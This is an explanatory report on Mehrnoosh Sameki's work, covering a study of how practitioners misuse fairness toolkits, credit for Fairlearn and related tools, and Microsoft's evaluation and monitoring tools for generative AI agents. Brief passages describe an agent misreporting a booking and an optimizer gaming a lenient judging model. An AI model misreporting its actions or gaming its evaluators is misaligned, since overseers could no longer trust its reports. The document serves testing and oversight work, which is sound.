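Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched people use Fairlearn and a similar IBM toolkit, AI Fairness 360. The eleven participants had dealt with fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each first used about 650 records to build a model that predicted which Portuguese secondary school students needed tutoring. Then, in an hour-long interview, they spent about half an hour exploring both toolkits and applied one to their model, thinking aloud as they worked.

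Nine of the eleven treated sex as a sensitive attribute, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes. All seven already had some experience of fairness problems, but none considered whether other features might reveal the same information, which is the mistake Sameki warns about.

The toolkits also influenced how participants framed the task. Seven had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, and five of them switched to predicting a class because the toolkits supported that better. Most copied code straight from the examples, and only one thought through what the choice of measure or sensitive attribute might mean. Sameki advises beginning with the harm, which requires more thought than most participants gave the task.

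The study's participants liked some things about Fairlearn. Eight noticed that it resembled scikit-learn, a machine learning library they already used, and several found Fairlearn's visual dashboard helpful for explaining results to colleagues. The Fairlearn team had stopped developing that dashboard by the time the study came out.

Deng and colleagues also ran an online survey, which 56 people completed in part and 21 in full. Of the 24 who answered a question about time pressure, 14 said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem. Only five of 31 respondents said their organisation had a defined process for fairness.

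Eleven first-time users are too few to show how common these mistakes are, and a short session encourages copying. But the participants said they would work the same way in their jobs, and the survey answers are consistent with this. The study didn't measure whether the toolkits made anyone's model fairer.

The project has since added teaching material. Weerts and colleagues describe a user guide that combines code with social context, and examples about realistic harms. This material addresses several of the criticisms in the study, but they report no test of whether users now make better choices.

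### Who did what

In her Microsoft Ignite profile, Sameki says she co-founded Fairlearn, Error Analysis and the Responsible AI Toolbox, which includes the dashboard. For InterpretML, she describes herself only as a contributor.

Her claim about Fairlearn depends on what counts as founding it. According to Fairlearn's *About Us*, Miro Dudik of Microsoft Research started it in 2018 as a package to accompany a research paper. He and Hanna Wallach then tried to adapt it for industry, and found that developers needed help measuring unfairness more than they needed the paper's method for reducing it. Many people from Azure Machine Learning and Microsoft Research expanded the project in late 2019. Sameki was part of that early team, and Weerts and colleagues thank her for "critical contributions to the initial Fairlearn project".

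A footnote in the 2020 white paper lists four writers, without Sameki, but Weerts and colleagues cite the paper with nine authors, including her. Four people probably wrote the text from material the larger group had produced, as the footnote suggests. Sameki is not an author of the 2023 paper or a current maintainer of Fairlearn, which has been independent of Microsoft since 2021.

Microsoft's *Sarah Bird*, a profile of its chief product officer for responsible AI, credits Bird with leading Fairlearn's product development, while Sameki's Data Council profile credits Sameki with the same role. Both profiles may be right if the two held the role at different times or Bird worked at a more senior level. Calling Sameki a "co-founder" is fair if the term refers to turning a research package into a usable toolkit, but she did not start the project or invent its original method.

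With Error Analysis, too, Sameki helped to found the public tool, but researchers had begun the underlying work earlier. Microsoft (2021) dates the research project to 2018 and credits the Azure tooling team with making the open-source release possible. Nushi names herself, Ece Kamar and Eric Horvitz as the research leads and lists Sameki among seven members of the tooling team.

For InterpretML, "contributor" is accurate. Its project page names Samuel Jenkins, Harsha Nori, Paul Koch and Rich Caruana as the creators, with equal credit.

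Sameki's strongest claim to credit is for the Responsible AI Toolbox. According to Microsoft Research's February 2023 account of its collaboration with Azure, she leads the Azure team responsible for these tools. That team reported that customers wanted to use the tools together, and the researchers worked out how the tools could exchange data. The two groups met weekly for two to three months to design the dashboard, which the Azure team then developed. The launch post, *Responsible AI dashboard* (2021), appeared under the username "mesameki", which is almost certainly hers. Microsoft Research led two later additions to the toolbox, one for fixing problems in training data and one for comparing successive versions of a model. The Azure team advised on how they would fit with the existing tools.

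## Testing generative AI

The Responsible AI Dashboard needs a test set with correct answers, and teams building on language models often don't have one. Sameki raised this problem with InfoQ in March 2023. She said companies had the same worries about language models as about earlier models, but that the new ones needed "fundamentally different tools".

A bank that trains a lending model must first collect past applications and their outcomes, and can set some aside for testing. Sameki had expected companies that build on existing language models to train them further on their own data. Because that was expensive, most only wrote instructions, sometimes with a few examples. They could launch an application very quickly without collecting the data they would need to test it.

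She also worried about over-reliance. Teams used to evaluate their models, sometimes with help from quality-assurance staff, but she saw some teams trust language models too readily because the models were so impressive.

Sameki suggested replacing the missing test set with data that an application's stakeholders write together or that software generates. Before release, developers should check that answers are grounded in the source material and do not leak personal data such as email addresses. Content filters should catch hateful or demeaning language. She also recommended red teaming, in which people try to make a system break its rules so that developers can find and fix its weaknesses. People should also stay involved after release.

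### Sameki's move to generative AI

By November 2024, Sameki was leading generative AI evaluation in Azure AI Studio, Microsoft's service for building AI applications, according to her profile for the Microsoft Ignite conference. Her sessions there on 20 November were a 45-minute talk on Azure's safety tools, including content filters, evaluations and monitoring, and a 15-minute demonstration of the AI reports that developers send to risk and compliance staff. Microsoft was still offering the reports only to customers who asked to join a private trial.

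In May 2025, Sameki and Sebastian Kohlmeier, another Microsoft product manager, wrote *Achieve End-to-End Observability in Azure AI Foundry*, which announced a public trial of a combined set of tools for testing and monitoring. The byline again lists her as "Principal PM Manager".

### How an evaluator works

An evaluator is a program that scores a system's output on one quality or risk. Many evaluators use a second language model as a judge. In an invented example, a company's assistant answers staff questions from a handbook, which gives new parents 16 weeks of leave:

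1. The developer supplies a test question: "How much parental leave do I get?"
2. The assistant finds the handbook passage and answers "18 weeks".
3. The evaluator combines the question, the passage and the answer with scoring instructions, which explain what each score from 1 to 5 means.
4. It sends all of this to the judging model.
5. The judge returns a score of 2 and a reason, which is that the passage says 16 weeks. The evaluator compares the score with a threshold, here 3, and records a fail.
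6. People score a sample of the same answers, and the developer checks how often the judge agrees with them.

The last step still needs human labels, but only for a sample. If the developer skips this step, nobody knows how far to trust the scores.

Groundedness also differs from truth. If the company raised its leave to 18 weeks but forgot to update the handbook, the assistant's answer would be correct but ungrounded. An answer of "16 weeks" would still pass the groundedness test, even though it would be wrong.

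Using a model to judge answers is cheap compared with using experts. In May 2025, Microsoft charged $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the judging model and $60 per million tokens the model generated. If each test used 2,000 tokens of input and 100 of output, scoring 2,000 answers would cost $92, or 4.6 cents each. That is close to the five cents per label that Sameki and her colleagues used to calculate the cost of their tweet experiments.

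### Why many flags can be false

Suppose the assistant gives 2,000 answers, of which 100 are ungrounded. The judge catches 90% of the ungrounded answers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Grounded | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 185 | 1,815 | 2,000 |

More than half of the 185 flags are false, because there are 19 times as many grounded answers as ungrounded ones. If the developers improved the assistant until only 20 answers were ungrounded, the same judge would raise 117 flags, and only 18 would be correct.

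The judge also makes the assistant look worse than it is, by flagging 9.25% of answers when only 5% are ungrounded. A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here, that is (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5%. The correction shows how many answers are bad but not which ones, so somebody still has to read the flagged answers.

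Finding the ten that the judge missed is harder. A reviewer who read 200 randomly chosen unflagged answers would expect to find about one of them and have nearly a one in three chance of finding none.

This judge agrees with the correct labels on 1,895 of the 2,000 answers, or about 95%. A judge that passed every answer would also score 95% while catching no failures. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of a judge when failures are rare, and developers should also ask for its catch rate and false-alarm rate.

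### What Microsoft has found about its judges

*Evaluating AI Agents* (kaiqi, 2026), a post under a Microsoft employee's username, has the most detailed figures. An agent is an AI system that can take actions by calling tools, such as a weather service or a booking system. The researchers generated 600 conversations between simulated users and agents that answered questions about places using Azure Maps. They varied the agents' instructions to make some excellent, some average and some bad. Five models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family then judged the conversations.

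The judges were inconsistent even on identical input. One evaluator, Intent Resolution, scores whether the agent understood and met the user's request. The researchers ran it 100 times on the same answer, with the settings that should produce the least variation. GPT-4.1 gave the answer a 3 in 40 runs and a 4 in 60. A team that required at least a 4 would fail this answer 40% of the time. Majority voting, which requesters use with human workers, would barely help, since taking the majority of three runs would raise the chance of a 4 from 60% to only 65%.

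Seven human experts also scored answers using the same instructions. They agreed with each other on 89% to 93% of pass-or-fail decisions, but on only 60% to 70% of exact scores. On relevance and on whether the agent used its tools correctly, the best models agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, but Intent Resolution was harder.

For that evaluator, kaiqi compares a pass-or-fail agreement of 75.6% with the human range. But a table in the same post gives 75.6% as the agreement between different judging models. Their agreement with the experts was 66.0%, and it rose to 75.7% with a revised version of the evaluator, still well below the human range.

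The revision raised precision, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that were right, from 61.6% to 90.5%, but lowered recall, the share of real positives it found, from 83.3% to 62.2%. The post doesn't specify whether "positive" means a fail or a pass, which a developer would need to know before choosing between the two versions. The new version misses 38% of bad answers if "positive" means a fail, or rejects 38% of good ones if it means a pass.

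According to the post, judges may favour models from their own family. The study could not test this, because the agents also ran on a GPT-4 model. Its figures also may not hold for newer judges such as GPT-5-mini, which Microsoft's undated documentation page *Agent evaluators* now recommends for complex evaluations.

### Evaluators for agents

A travel agent program might reply "I've booked your flight for Monday" after booking it for Tuesday. The reply looks fine, so an evaluator also has to examine the agent's steps. The May 2025 launch included evaluators that checked whether an agent understood the request, stuck to its task and called the right tools. Microsoft now lists nine evaluators for agents. Some score the final result, and others check details such as whether the agent gave a tool the right date or properly used what the tool returned.

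Eight of the nine use a judging model. The other compares the agent's steps with a list the developer wrote, which makes it consistent. But in its strictest mode, it fails an agent that reaches the right result through different steps.

Three of the nine are still in preview, a trial stage that Microsoft does not recommend for live systems. They test whether the agent completed the task, followed its instructions and understood the user, which are probably most customers' main concerns. Microsoft also advises against using several of the tool evaluators when an agent searches the web or runs code, which many agents do.

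### From Azure AI Studio to Microsoft Foundry

The product has changed its name twice. Sameki's Ignite profile calls it Azure AI Studio, while the description of one of her sessions on the same page uses the newer name, Azure AI Foundry. A year later, Kohlmeier's *Observability in Foundry Control Plane* (2025) calls it Microsoft Foundry. That release grouped similar evaluation results so that developers could see where failures clustered. Error Analysis does much the same for predictive models, so some older ideas still applied.

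Kohlmeier (2026) announced in *Generally Available* that Microsoft had made evaluations, monitoring and tracing generally available in March 2026, which means that Microsoft supports them for use in live systems. A trace is a record of everything an agent did, including the tools it called and the results it received. Since May, according to Microsoft (2026), developers have also been able to score traces from agents running on other companies' cloud services.

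Some later features address the shortage of test data that Sameki described in 2023. In *Build 2026*, Kohlmeier (2026) introduced previews of simulated users that hold long test conversations with an agent, and of a tool that turns real traces into test sets. Real conversations make more realistic tests than invented ones, but a trace records what the agent did, which may have been wrong.

Foundry can also score a sample of live conversations. The 2025 launch post used the example of ten conversations an hour, or 240 a day. At that rate, a fault affecting one answer in 5,000 would take about three weeks, on average, to appear in the sample.

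Another feature, Agent Optimizer, looks for changes to an agent's instructions that raise its scores. If the judge scores some kind of answer too highly, the optimizer may find instructions that produce more such answers. Developers should therefore have people check the highest-scoring version, even if they have already checked the judge.

Colleagues wrote these later announcements and did not credit Sameki with any particular feature. Her name appears on a related project outside Foundry.

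### ASSERT and the Agent Control Specification

On 2 June 2026, Microsoft released ASSERT, a free tool that generates tests from a written description of how an AI system should behave. The acknowledgements of Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* list Sameki first of the five people on the product management team. They also list more than 20 scientists and a separate engineering team.

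A developer might write that a customer support agent may give small refunds but must pass likely fraud to a person. ASSERT turns this into a detailed list of acceptable and unacceptable behaviours, which the developer can correct. It then generates test conversations, runs them and records each trace. Finally, a judging model checks whether the agent broke a rule and, if so, identifies the rule and the action responsible.

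This is close to the automated test generation that Sameki called for in 2023, and it also supplies a standard to judge against. But the tests can only be as good as the written rules. If the developer forgets to mention refunds for cancelled orders, ASSERT may never test them.

In Microsoft's tests on five kinds of behaviour, ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour as a simpler in-house method and found about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting. These results are encouraging, but the comparison was not independent.

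The judges agreed with people in 80% to 90% of cases, and people agreed with each other in about 90%. Microsoft doesn't give separate catch and false-alarm rates. The invented judge above had 95% agreement, but more than half its flags were false. False flags should be less of a problem in ASSERT, because it looks for situations where agents are likely to fail. If half of the 2,000 answers had been ungrounded, about 95% of the same judge's flags would have been correct. Microsoft warns that judges can be unreliable on subtle rules and ASSERT does not replace human review.

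The company released the Agent Control Specification on the same day. It is a standard way to attach checks to an agent at five points, including when a user's request arrives, before a tool runs and before the answer goes out. A check on the support agent could block any refund over $100, regardless of the language model's output.

Sameki and Sarah Bird were listed to speak that day at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, on governing open-source agents. Sameki's QCon AI talk on 16 December 2026 will cover both tools. According to the talk's abstract, developers should use ASSERT to find where an agent breaks its rules, turn the findings into checks that run while the agent works, and improve those checks with evidence from real use.

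Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) calls the specification's controls "deterministic", meaning that the same input always gives the same result. This is true of a $100 limit, but the post also includes language-model judges among the possible controls, and Microsoft's own study found that such judges can score the same answer differently from one run to the next. A fixed rule is the safer choice when it can express the policy.
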